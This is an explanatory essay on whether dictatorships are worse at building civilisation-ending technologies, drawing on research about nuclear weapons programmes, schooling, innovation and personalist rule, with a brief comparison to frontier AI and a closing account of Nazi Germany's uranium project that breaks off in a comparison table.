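# Does dictatorship hold back world-ending technology? The record on nuclear weapons and advanced AI

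## The claim that dictatorship holds back dangerous technology

A dictatorship, or autocracy, is a state in which people cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections. Some people argue that such states are bad at building technologies powerful enough to end civilisation. They say the rulers keep the population poorly educated and the scientists frightened, so the hardest projects fail, come late or never begin. Others point out that dictators have run some of the largest weapons programmes in history, and that Stalin's Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after it began serious work on one. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, because some states that tried to build them failed and others succeeded. The evidence from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is newer and less settled.

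### The chain of premises

Set out in full, the claim has four steps:

1. A dictator stays in power with the support of a small group.
2. He therefore neglects mass education and independent science, or fears them.
3. A technology that could end civilisation needs both.
4. So dictatorships build such technologies less often than democracies do, or later.

Nobody seems to have made the whole argument in one place. Different writers argue for different steps, usually for their own purposes, and much of the difficulty is in connecting the steps.

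The idea of the small group comes from selectorate theory, developed by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. In this theory, every ruler needs a winning coalition, the people whose support keeps him in office. He can reward them with private goods, which only the coalition receives (cash, licences, posts), or with public goods, which everyone enjoys (roads, schools, courts). If he has $100 million to spend and his coalition is 1,000 officers and officials, he can give each of them $100,000, which buys a good deal of loyalty. With a coalition of ten million voters, he could give each only $10, so he would do better to build schools. Bueno de Mesquita therefore writes in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* that under many undemocratic systems "good policy is bad politics".

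This reasoning explains why a dictator might neglect education, but not why he would fear it, and some dictatorships have not neglected it. *Building Blocks of Politics*, a lay overview of the theory on the web forum LessWrong, lists the Soviet Union among the states that provide very few public goods. A commenter objected that the country had offered free health care to everyone and free higher education to anyone who could pass the exams, and said they had benefited from both.

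*Development and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs 2005), which also appeared as the Hoover Institution's *Richer but Not Freer*, argues that autocrats have reason to fear "coordination goods", public goods that help opponents organise but matter relatively little for economic growth. These are political rights, wider human rights, a free press and accessible higher education. Higher education is included because it teaches people to communicate and organise, which enlarges the pool of possible rivals. Using data on about 150 countries from 1970 to 1999, the essay found that allowing a free press and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 per cent. By the essay's account, primary schooling carried no such danger, so North Korea's rulers risked little by committing themselves to a literacy rate above 95 per cent.

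This supports only part of the premise about education. A dictator has no strong reason to keep his people illiterate, but he does have a reason to restrict university places and the free exchange of ideas, which physicists need more than most people do. Even so, a state can close its universities to most of the population and still train several thousand excellent engineers. The Hoover Institution essay also reports that countries can grow quickly while suppressing coordination goods, except at the highest levels of income per head. That exception would support the claim if it arises because the richest economies depend on free inquiry, but this explanation is a guess.

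Rulers also differ from one another. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, modelled leaders who face a threat of revolution and found that they may either suppress public goods, so that rebels cannot organise, or supply more of them to appease the rebels. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Dunst, in *Autocrats’ Bad Education*, argues that autocrats use their school systems to entrench themselves, which harms their economies in the long run. His subject is economic performance, which is only distantly related to weapons.

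Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, is the main authority on the step from science to weapons. Hymans (2012), in *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency*, starts from the claim that a bomb project tends to run well when its scientists and engineers are well motivated, and badly when they are not. Replying to reviewers in McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, he said that good managers give the workers ample resources, let them control their own work process, and win their emotional commitment, most likely through national pride. In his account, political leaders help by inspiring the workers and removing obstacles, but do harm when they try to command the work itself.

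Hymans's argument is about how a state treats the scientists it has. It does not depend on a well-educated population, so it does not support the part of the claim about mass education.

The conclusion has less direct support. *A Democratic China and Russia Would be More of a Challenge*, an opinion piece in International Policy Digest, makes the similar argument that authoritarian rule leaves China and Russia less dangerous than they could be, because officers rise through loyalty, officials waste investment and nobody can correct the ruler's mistakes. But the piece is about national power in general and does not discuss nuclear weapons or AI. It also allows for exceptions, including Nazi Germany, which was good at generating military strength.

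### The case on the other side

A ruler who answers to nobody can put money, labour and talent into a single project and keep them there for decades. In *Making it Personal* (2012), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, political scientists then at Cornell University, make this argument about dictators who dominate their own regimes. Few people can veto such a dictator's plans, so he can give a very large share of national income to a nuclear project that others at home would rather not fund. North Korea under Kim Jong Il spent heavily on the bomb while large numbers of its people starved. By one estimate they cite, its nuclear weapons still cost $700 million a year around 2011, nearly 2 per cent of its economy. Sanctions also deter such a dictator less, since he can draw on the treasury for his own comforts and blame foreigners for the hardship.

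Dictators also have a motive to seek nuclear weapons that democratic leaders lack. A dictator who builds a strong army gives power to generals who may overthrow him. A nuclear programme gives the new military strength to scientists, who have no troops, and the finished weapon deters foreign governments from removing him.

Selectorate theory fits this behaviour well. A school benefits everybody, but a weapon that keeps the ruler in office benefits him and his coalition most. A ruler may therefore underfund the universities while funding one programme generously, supplying it first and exempting it from the controls that hamper the rest of the country's science.

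A dictator's attention brings a project both money and interference. In his reply in the roundtable of McAllister and colleagues, Hymans described Mao Zedong's great interest in the bomb as both a blessing and a curse for China's project. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how often a dictator supplies a project without meddling in it.

### Kinds of dictatorship

"Dictatorship" is too broad a word for this argument, and political scientists use narrower ones, such as "personalist dictatorship", in which a single person controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and no party or army can check him. Way and Weeks identify such regimes with an index built from eight questions, including whether high office depends on the leader's favour, whether the top party committee merely approves his decisions, and whether he personally controls the security forces. Stalin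 and Mao count as personalist on this index, but Nikita Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who later led the same two party-states, do not.

A neo-patrimonial state runs on personal loyalty and favour. In its opposite, the legal-rational state described by the German sociologist Max Weber, offices, rules and professional standards bind both rulers and officials. Hymans places real states on a spectrum between the two, along which they often move.

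Personalism concerns who can check a dictator, while neo-patrimonialism concerns how the offices beneath him work. A personalist dictator can have a highly developed bureaucracy, and Way and Weeks cite Stalin's Soviet Union as a regime that was personalist but not neo-patrimonial. But in the roundtable of McAllister and colleagues, Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, called the Soviet Union neo-patrimonial at the time it got the bomb and ranked its nuclear project as the second most efficient in history.

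If Fuhrmann is right about that label, the most famous bomb built under a dictator is an exception to Hymans's theory about institutions, but if Way and Weeks are right, the theory would predict it from a state with working offices, however murderous its ruler. The risk is that scholars will call a state legal-rational because its bomb project went well, and then use the label to explain the success. Hymans grants that problems with measurement hold back the field, and he places little weight on the numerical index of government capacity in his own book.

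Neither end of the spectrum corresponds neatly to democracy or dictatorship. India was a democracy for nearly all of the time it was developing its bomb, yet Fuhrmann puts it among the states with neo-patrimonial tendencies, based on the same index. Hymans considers it a rare developing country with strong legal-rational institutions. He also distinguishes between dictatorships. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview for The Diplomat, he told Keck (2012) that Saddam Hussein simply was the Iraqi state, whereas the Chinese Communist Party was a real institution that could now and then restrain Mao. Evidence that neo-patrimonial states build bombs badly therefore applies to some dictatorships and some democracies, and has little bearing on a dictatorship with a disciplined civil service.

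### Four questions that people run together

To say that dictatorship "holds back" a technology may mean any of several things:

- whether a regime wants the technology
- whether it starts a dedicated effort to build it
- whether it finishes
- whether it could have invented the technology before anyone else.

Researchers who study nuclear weapons distinguish exploring the bomb from pursuing it. A state explores the bomb when it looks into the option, and pursues it when it mounts a dedicated effort on orders from its political leaders. It completes the effort when it first tests a weapon successfully or has a usable one.

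Dictatorship may make states more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme but less likely to finish it. Way and Weeks find that personalist regimes are substantially more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, while Hymans argues that badly institutionalised states do poorly at completing them. These claims can both be right. If one type of regime were twice as likely to start a programme and half as likely to finish it, it would produce as many bombs as its rivals, all else being equal. Looking only at failed projects, or only at new ones, would therefore give a misleading picture of whether dictatorship holds back nuclear weapons.

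The mismatch is reversed in rich democracies. Hymans told Keck that Japan and South Korea could build a bomb, so whether they do depends on political intention. In that sense, he thinks they are more dangerous than the poorer states that usually cause alarm. He adds that a Japanese prime minister who wanted a bomb would face very high domestic legal and institutional barriers.

Statistics on later projects are very weak evidence about inventing the technology first. Way and Weeks's data begin in 1946, a year after the United States had tested and used the bomb, so every project in them belongs to a state that already knew a bomb would work. Copying a weapon that is known to work is a different task from discovering how to make the first one. The only evidence on discovery comes from the handful of wartime projects, one of which succeeded before the war ended.

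### What a bomb needs

A nuclear weapon uses a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further atoms. Few materials can sustain the reaction fast enough to explode, and the two most important are hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and a plant must separate it from a nearly identical form of uranium to reach a purity of about 90 per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Enriched uranium and plutonium are called fissile material.

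Besides fissile material, a bomb needs a design that brings the material together quickly enough, and an industry able to supply the raw materials, the electricity and the plants. The Manhattan Project, the American programme of the Second World War, shows how the burden falls. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives its spending to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost in 1945 dollars | Share |
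|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
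| Total | $1,890 million | |

The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, a little under 1 per cent of what the war cost the United States. About 80 per cent of the money went on plants to produce fissile material. The B-29 bomber cost more than the project, at about $3 billion in wartime dollars, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

The Manhattan Project's workforce grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was very high, and Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people in total had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250. He has seen estimates of 600,000 for the Soviet project, a similar share of a population of about 170 million. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, employed a couple of thousand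 people at most.

On the whole, these figures favour the counter-case. A dictator can order enormous plants to be built quickly, and building them does not require a highly educated population. But the work that took a small share of the spending may have been a large share of the difficulty. Wellerstein counts chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how among the hard parts, and those take trained people, whom a state ruled by fear may lack or ignore. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

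The Manhattan Project is also an awkward yardstick because it was itself centralised and secret. An army general, Leslie Groves, ran it. The government built towns for its workers and kept them off the maps. Oak Ridge had 75,000 residents by the end of the war and Hanford 50,000, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, and most of the workers had no idea what they were making. A democracy built the first bomb by suspending, within the project, much of the openness that people credit for the success of democratic science.

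Workers on the Manhattan Project could still quit. About 20 per cent of construction workers at Hanford left each month, and Wellerstein reports three resignations for every dismissal. He suspects that fewer Soviet workers had that choice. Such turnover probably did not help the project. Foreign help did, and Hymans cites the project as a great example of a well-run programme that benefited from it. The command structure above the scientists resembled a dictatorship's, so if democracy gave the United States an advantage, it probably lay in the scientists the country could attract and the freedom they had in their own work.

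### What frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. To make one, developers run vast amounts of text, computer code and images through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the material well. They then train it further to carry out tasks. They need data, money, and skilled researchers and engineers. Above all they need compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Data centres house these chips by the tens of thousands and use as much electricity as a town.

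Like fissile material, compute is scarce, expensive and physical, but companies sell chips on a world market. A state can therefore buy them unless foreign governments forbid the sale, whereas the Manhattan Project had to produce its own fissile material. Private firms, rather than ministries, do most AI development. A trained model is a computer file, and some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A state may thus obtain a powerful system that its own scientists could not have made, which has no real parallel in the history of the bomb.

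Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how long an achievement lasts. A bomb of the 1945 design would still destroy a city, but an AI model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. A dictatorship's success in AI is therefore a matter of how far ahead of or behind its rivals it is, and it has to keep paying for chips and people to hold its position.

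## Schooling and science under dictatorships

Unelected governments built most of the world's primary school systems. Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that states use mass education to keep order. In her account, when mass violence threatens a state, its leaders begin to worry about the moral character of ordinary people and to doubt that repression or concessions alone will prevent more violence. Schools that teach obedience then become an attractive way to prevent rebellion. If she is right, a ruler who fears his people has a reason to educate them, at least up to a point.

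### Schools before democracy

Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has also measured how much schooling came before democracy. She collected enrolment figures for 38 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1828 to 1945, and also used a wider set covering 111 countries from 1820 to 2010.

In Europe and Latin America, central governments began to fund, run or regulate primary schools an average of 107 years before their countries became democracies, and made schooling compulsory about 52 years before. Among all countries that became democracies, an average of 60 per cent of children were in primary school twenty years before the change, and 70 per cent just before it. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region without a large majority of children in primary school twenty years before democracy.

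After allowing for the worldwide rise in school enrolment, Paglayan could not distinguish the effect of democracy from zero, and even the upper end of her margin of error was below 6 percentage points. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that democracy expanded schooling. Enrolment did usually rise after a country became democratic, by about 30 percentage points in a simple before-and-after comparison, but it was also rising in the same years in countries that stayed autocratic, especially after 1945.

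Democracy expanded primary schooling mainly where most children had none before, which was the case in about a quarter of the countries that democratised. Primary enrolment grew considerably in Chile, which was one of these countries, but barely changed in Uruguay, which was similarly developed but already had most children in school. Where most families already had access to a primary school, democracy expanded secondary schooling instead. Dictatorships are therefore more likely to lack secondary than primary education, and this matters to an industrial project, which needs technicians as well as people who can read.

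The early school laws fit the explanation about obedience. Frederick II of Prussia decreed compulsory schooling in the countryside in 1763, and France passed its first primary education law in 1833, under a monarchy. Both governments wanted loyal subjects who shared a language, paid their taxes and would fight for the country. Some rulers warned that schools should not encourage industry or help the poor to rise. APSIA's *Stories from Our Community*, a profile from an association of schools of international affairs, reports that Paglayan's evidence also covers democracies, including the United States, that used primary schools to prevent rebellion.

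Schools with this purpose may teach few useful skills. Across countries, the correlation between the years young people spend in school and their mathematics scores is only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. High enrolment is therefore weak evidence that a country has people who could run a reactor. But some dictators wanted skilled workers. Stalin's government expanded primary schooling in the 1920s and 1930s partly because the Five-Year Plans needed such workers, and China's Communist Party rewrote the curriculum in the 1950s to include practical technical skills.

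### Spending and test scores

The evidence that democracies educate people better is mostly about spending and enrolment. V-Dem (2022), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, collected this evidence in a policy brief for the European Union. According to the brief, a move from autocracy to democracy goes with an increase of up to 30 per cent in education spending as a share of national income. Democracy also raises secondary enrolment by almost 70 per cent in the long run. In Africa, introducing real multiparty elections raised education spending by the equivalent of 1.1 per cent of national income.

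V-Dem wrote the brief under a contract to set out the case for democracy, and some of the results in it are less secure than they appear. Paglayan re-examined the African evidence and found that the effect on primary school spending disappeared once she accounted for the trend in other countries. The result for secondary schools is easier to accept, because she also found that secondary enrolment increased after democratisation.

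According to the brief, democracies also tend to move money from universities to primary schools, which benefits people with less education. This complicates the claim that dictatorship holds back dangerous technology. Suppose a dictatorship spends 3 per cent of its national income on education and gives a third of that to universities. A democracy of the same size spends 3.9 per cent, or 30 per cent more, but gives universities only a quarter. Universities then receive about 1 per cent of national income in both countries, so the democracy doesn't necessarily have more physicists, even though its citizens are better educated on average.

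Higher spending also does not guarantee better teaching. In *Do Democracies Provide Better Education?*, Dahlum and Knutsen (2017) compared international student test results from 128 countries, going back to 1965. They found no systematic evidence that children learn more in democracies. The result held in rich and poor countries, and at high and low levels of state capacity. Democracies enrol more children, from more varied backgrounds, which could have lowered their average scores, but this did not explain the result.

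They suggest two reasons. Reforms that improve teaching are hard to carry out, even for a well-meaning government with plenty of money. Voters can also see more easily whether a school has opened than whether its pupils are learning, so politicians can expect to win fewer votes by improving teaching than by opening schools.

Dictatorships differed more from one another in test scores than democracies did. In *Democracies are no better at educating students than autocracies*, an article for a general audience, Dahlum and Knutsen drew examples from the 2015 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, comparing Singapore and China with the United States and Norway. China entered only four of its richer regions, so its result is a weak measure of Chinese schooling as a whole. That matters less here, because a state that wants several thousand engineers can recruit them from its best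 regions.

The averages may hide a difference in the kind of skill that pupils acquire. Rafailova's doctoral thesis, *The effects of political regimes on school quality and learning outcomes* (2024), separated subjects that call for critical thinking from those that depend on specific knowledge. Democracy was associated with higher scores in the first group but not in the second. Rafailova argues that autocrats do not cultivate critical thinking, and uses Russia as a case study of how they can discourage it. If the same weakness persists among professional scientists, this would give some support to the claim that dictatorship holds back world-ending technology. The weakness would probably hinder the invention of a new weapon more than the copying of a known one. But school tests are only distantly related to either task, and Dahlum and Knutsen found only some evidence of a democratic advantage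 in reading.

### Universities

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a dictatorship that trained scientists and engineers on a huge scale. Official Soviet statistics give the following numbers of students in higher education:

| Academic year | Students |
|---|---|
| 1927–28 | about 170,000 |
| 1940–41 | about 810,000 |
| 1950–51 | about 1,250,000 |

Engineering grew especially fast. The Soviet Union had fewer than 50,000 engineers with degrees in 1928 and about 290,000 at the start of 1941. By the mid-1950s its institutes were graduating at least twice as many engineers a year as American universities. These figures somewhat overstate the Soviet achievement, since they include evening and correspondence students and many of the courses were narrow, but the growth was far too large for differences in definition to explain.

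During the expansion, the state was persecuting its existing experts. In 1928 it put 53 engineers and managers from the coal industry on trial for sabotage. Stalin wanted technical specialists who owed their careers to his regime, and the new institutes took in many students from working-class families. Higher education can help a ruler's opponents to organise, but he can reduce that danger by expanding engineering, controlling who gets a place and forbidding open political debate.

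Other dictators did serious damage to their universities. The Khmer Rouge closed Cambodia's after taking power in 1975. Iran's revolutionary government shut its universities in 1980 and kept them closed for more than two years while it removed staff and rewrote courses. Mao's government, which had taught many millions of people to read, disrupted Chinese higher education for a decade from 1966. The Nazis dismissed Jewish scholars from German universities.

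These attacks may be part of how a ruler becomes a dictator. Panaro (2026), in *Autocratization through academic capture*, argues that they are a distinct way of dismantling democracy, though scholars often treat them as a side effect. If Panaro is right, rulers should often damage universities while consolidating power, even if they later want the universities' help. The damage isn't always permanent. China has since overtaken the United States in the number of scientific publications, according to *The politics of academic innovation* (2020), although publication counts are a poor measure of quality.

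### Innovation

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that liberal, democratic societies are better at producing new ideas. Economists and political scientists call this the Popper hypothesis, and they usually test it with patents. Democracies innovate more than autocracies, but they are also richer on average, so the comparison alone cannot show that democracy is the cause.

Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. They compared how patenting changed in countries that became democratic with how it changed over the same period in countries that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no direct positive effect of democracy on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

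*The impacts of democracy on innovation*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, reports the opposite result. It covers 132 countries from 1980 to 2017, measures innovation by applications for patents and trademarks, and uses a method that accounts for each country's earlier record of innovation. Democracy had a positive effect on these measures. But a trademark protects a brand name, so a rise in trademarks may reflect busier commerce rather than better science.

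Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Democracy's limited impact on innovation*, studied 61 developing countries from 2013 to 2020, using a broad index of innovation that covers knowledge, technology and creative work. They found no significant relationship between democracy and innovation with any of three statistical methods. Eight years is a short time for political institutions to change, so the study could easily have missed a slow effect.

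Ahmed and colleagues note that Gao's team took its patents from an American database and that patents do not represent a whole country's innovation. These problems are worse for the question here, because Soviet inventors had little reason to seek American patents and governments keep the most important work on nuclear weapons secret. A dictatorship could therefore be poor at commercial invention but good at developing weapons, and patent data would show only the weakness.

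Academic and press freedom seem to matter more for innovation than democracy as such. In data on 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, an improvement of one standard deviation in academic freedom was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications and 29 per cent more citations of those patents. In a sample of 130 countries from 2000 to 2010, democracy was linked to innovation mainly through a free press. An autocrat has more reason to restrict these freedoms than any others. But he can grant scientists some freedom within a laboratory while denying it to everyone outside, and national averages would not show this.

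### Growth under personal rule

Averages for all dictatorships may hide the ones that do the most harm. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, divides autocracies into personalist and institutionalised ones. In its data, which cover up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010, average annual economic growth was 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones.

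To get closer to cause and effect, they estimated how income per person changed when a country moved from one type of regime to another. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, events that affected every country in a given year, and each country's income over the previous four years. Economic crises often bring down governments, so without the last adjustment they could have attributed a slump to the new regime when it began under the old one.

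The test used seven pairings, each combining a measure of personal rule with a list of autocracies. The table gives the estimated difference in income per person in the first year of personalist rule.

| Measure of personal rule | Against institutionalised autocracies | Against democracies | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation of power, first list | −0.99% | −0.96% | Yes |
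| Consolidation of power, second list | −1.10% | −1.15% | Yes |
| Type of regime | −0.64% | −0.24% | No |
| Control of party and security forces | +0.12% | +0.12% | No |
| Constraints on the executive | +0.06% | +0.14% | No |
| Concentration of power in the presidency | +0.23% | +0.03% | No |
| Bodies able to veto policy | −0.86% | −0.90% | Yes |

Institutionalised autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies in any of the seven tests. Three tests showed a clear growth penalty for personal rule, but two of them used the same measure of personal rule, so the finding depends on two of the six measures. The six agree poorly with one another, including on whether Mao's China was personalist. The paper has not gone through peer review. It gives moderate support to the idea that personal rule harms growth, and almost none to the idea that dictatorship in general does.

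The evidence on schooling is also mixed. Using the veto measure, Blattman and colleagues found lower primary and secondary enrolment under personalist rulers than in institutionalised autocracies, as selectorate theory would predict for rulers with very small coalitions. With the measure of consolidated power, the difference in enrolment was too small to be reliable, and low private investment was the more noticeable problem.

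Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, adds that the harm appears only at extreme levels of personal rule. A test that sorts autocracies into two groups would obscure such an effect, because it would put a moderately dominant leader in the same group as Saddam Hussein. If Timoneda is right, dictatorship harms the economies of a small number of countries, though some of them have tried to build a nuclear bomb.

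Slow growth is an indirect handicap. A determined ruler who lost 1 per cent of national income in one year could still go ahead by taking money from something else. The same loss repeated for decades would matter more, because it would leave him with a weaker industry to draw on. Blattman and colleagues calculate that one extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 per cent richer after fifty years.

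### How many educated people a bomb needs

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear weapon. The test became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Three physicists with recent doctorates and no experience in weapons work attempted a design using only unclassified information. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had produced one that the laboratory considered credible.

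People have cited the experiment ever since as evidence that a few competent physicists can design a bomb, and that keeping the design secret therefore offers limited protection. Almost any dictatorship with a university could find three physicists. But the participants had trained at good American universities, knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and did not have to build anything.

Making the fissile material is a much larger task. Enrichment plants, reactors and chemical separation works need thousands of engineers, along with chemists, metallurgists, electricians and machinists. These people must work to fine tolerances for years, and a welder's mistake can shut down a plant just as a physicist's can. The workers below them need much less education. At Oak Ridge, many operators of the electromagnetic machines for separating uranium were young women not long out of high school,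 and they did the job well.

A country's size matters more here than its average level of schooling. If one adult in a thousand is an engineer, a country with 200 million adults has 200,000 engineers, and a project that employs 5,000 takes 2.5 per cent of them. A country with 5 million adults would need all its engineers for the same project. The larger country could build the plants even if most of its people had never finished primary school. The Soviet Union had about 290,000 engineers on the eve of its war with Germany, so the project would have taken less than 2 per cent of them.

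The limit is therefore the supply of trained specialists. Mass schooling matters mainly because it widens the pool they come from and provides technicians to work under them. The claim about low education has some force in a small, poor country, where weak schools may leave too few of either, but weak schools are unlikely to be decisive in a large country. A dictator can train the people he needs in a few good institutes or send them abroad to study, but he can lose them within a few years if he arrests them or drives them into exile.

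## Nazi Germany's uranium project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei could split when neutrons struck them. Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had worked with them until she fled the Nazis that summer, helped explain the result. Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum theory. Yet when the war ended in 1945, Germany had no bomb and had never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

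People who argue that dictatorship holds back dangerous technology cite this case more often than any other. The Nazis drove out their Jewish physicists and rejected modern physics as Jewish, and in the popular account this is why they lost the race for the bomb. Historians disagree about how much either mattered, and some of the other causes of the failure could have stopped a democracy too.

### The scientists who left

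A law of April 1933 removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. Within a few years German universities had lost about one in seven of their physicists and chemists, and nearly one in five of their mathematicians. Ute Deichmann, a historian of science, gave higher figures to the Minnesota Daily, saying that 25 per cent of chemists and 16 to 25 per cent of physicists emigrated or lost their posts. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* puts the average loss across all subjects at 14.3 per cent and attributes about nine in ten of the losses to "racial" reasons.

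The economist Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) used the dismissals and later Allied bombing to compare how losing scientists and losing buildings affected university research. Some departments lost many of their staff while others lost nobody, and the bombing also damaged buildings unevenly, so Waldinger could compare departments that suffered each kind of loss with those that escaped it. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientific talent cut its research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. If output follows a bell curve, the first loss would move a department from the middle of a list of a hundred to about 58th place, and the second to about 52nd.

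Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* followed German university physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing colleagues made those who stayed less productive. The harm to German science therefore came mainly from losing the work of the scientists who left.

The uranium project employed a few dozen scientists in its early years, and Germany still had more than enough good physicists to fill those places. But the project could have lacked a particular idea, and there is some evidence that it did.

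In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, worked out that a uranium bomb would need nearly pure uranium-235 and would rely on the fast neutrons that fission releases. They seriously underestimated the amount of uranium required, but their physics was right. Their memorandum led Britain to set up a committee. Reed (2020) judges in *Piles of piles* that the committee's 1941 report was the most important stimulus to the American project that summer.

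Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) identifies this as the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme, because officials had no sound scientific basis for committing large sums. Frisch and Peierls had studied under many of the same teachers as the physicists who stayed in Germany, so those physicists could presumably have done the same calculation, and they had more than five years to try.

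Many other refugees worked on the Allied bomb:

| Scientist | Departure | Work for the Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Bethe | Lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 | Headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos |
| Leo Szilard | Left Berlin in 1933 | Developed the first reactor with Enrico Fermi |
| Edward Teller | Left Göttingen in 1933 | Theoretical physics at Los Alamos |
| James Franck | Resigned at Göttingen in protest in 1933 | Headed the chemistry division of the Chicago laboratory |
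| Eugene Wigner | Lost his post in Berlin in 1933 | Led the design of the Hanford reactors |
| Franz Simon | Left Breslau in 1933 | Uranium enrichment research in Britain |
| Klaus Fuchs | Fled as a communist student in 1933 | Theoretical physics at Los Alamos |

Fermi himself left Fascist Italy in 1938, when its new race laws threatened his Jewish wife.

The dismissals thus moved scientists from one side to the other and also spread alarm. Szilard and Teller conceived the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Walker (2024) argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that without the fear of a German bomb, the United States would not have had one by the summer of 1945. Nazi rule may therefore have delayed a German bomb while bringing forward the world's first. If so, the case supports the claim about dictatorships but gives little reason to think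 that they slow dangerous technology for the world as a whole.

### "German physics"

Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led a campaign for what they called "German physics". They rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish, and wanted physics to rely on experiment instead of abstract mathematics. The quarrel over Einstein began in the 1920s, but after 1933 Lenard and Stark had allies in the government.

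In 1937 the newspaper of the SS, the Nazi party's security force, attacked Heisenberg as a "white Jew" for defending Einstein's theories. The SS investigated him for about a year before clearing him. He also lost the chance to succeed his teacher, Arnold Sommerfeld, as professor in Munich. The post went to Wilhelm Müller, who opposed modern theoretical physics.

The campaign against modern physics affected university appointments more than weapons research. A biographical essay, *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, describes a five-point agreement under which the party withdrew from physicists' scientific disputes. It presents Heisenberg's later appointment at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin as a clear victory for modern physics. According to an account from the South African Military History Society, the uranium project helped physicists restore the standing of relativity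 and quantum theory.

The war seems to have weakened the ideology before it could do the project much harm. Heisenberg wrote the project's theory of reactors in the winter of 1939–40, and the ideology's campaigners did not stop him. Only a state that controlled its universities could have imposed such a doctrine, so any harm it did can be attributed to dictatorship. But the regime gave way when officials wanted the physicists' help, much as Stalin later did with Soviet physicists.

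### The decisions of 1942

The German army took over the uranium research when the war began in September 1939. Its scientists worked on separating uranium-235 and on experimental reactors. Progress was modest, but Germany was winning the war quickly with ordinary weapons and, as Walker points out, did not appear to need powerful new ones.

By December 1941 the German advance had stalled outside Moscow. Erich Schumann, who oversaw army research, wrote to the institutes that the work could be justified only if it was certain to have a practical use in the foreseeable future. After a review, the army handed the project to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council, in 1942. That June Heisenberg and other scientists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Heisenberg told him that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some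 construction, including a bunker for a large experimental reactor, and supported the research from then on, but he did not order an industrial programme. He wrote in his memoirs that the scientists had asked for surprisingly little.

Until then the two sides had made roughly equal progress on reactors. In the spring and summer of 1942, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago each built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, though neither reactor could sustain a chain reaction unaided. The Allies then built an industry while the Germans continued laboratory work. The table mainly uses figures from Popp and colleagues.

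| | Germany | The Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About 10 million marks ($4 million at the 1940 exchange rate) | Nearly $2 billion |
| People | A few dozen scientists in the early years | A peak workforce of about 125,000 |
| Uranium metal | 13.7 tonnes made in the whole war | 100 tonnes in a single reactor at Oak Ridge |
| Heavy water | 1.4 tonnes in the last reactor experiment | About 30 tonnes made by the end of 1945 |

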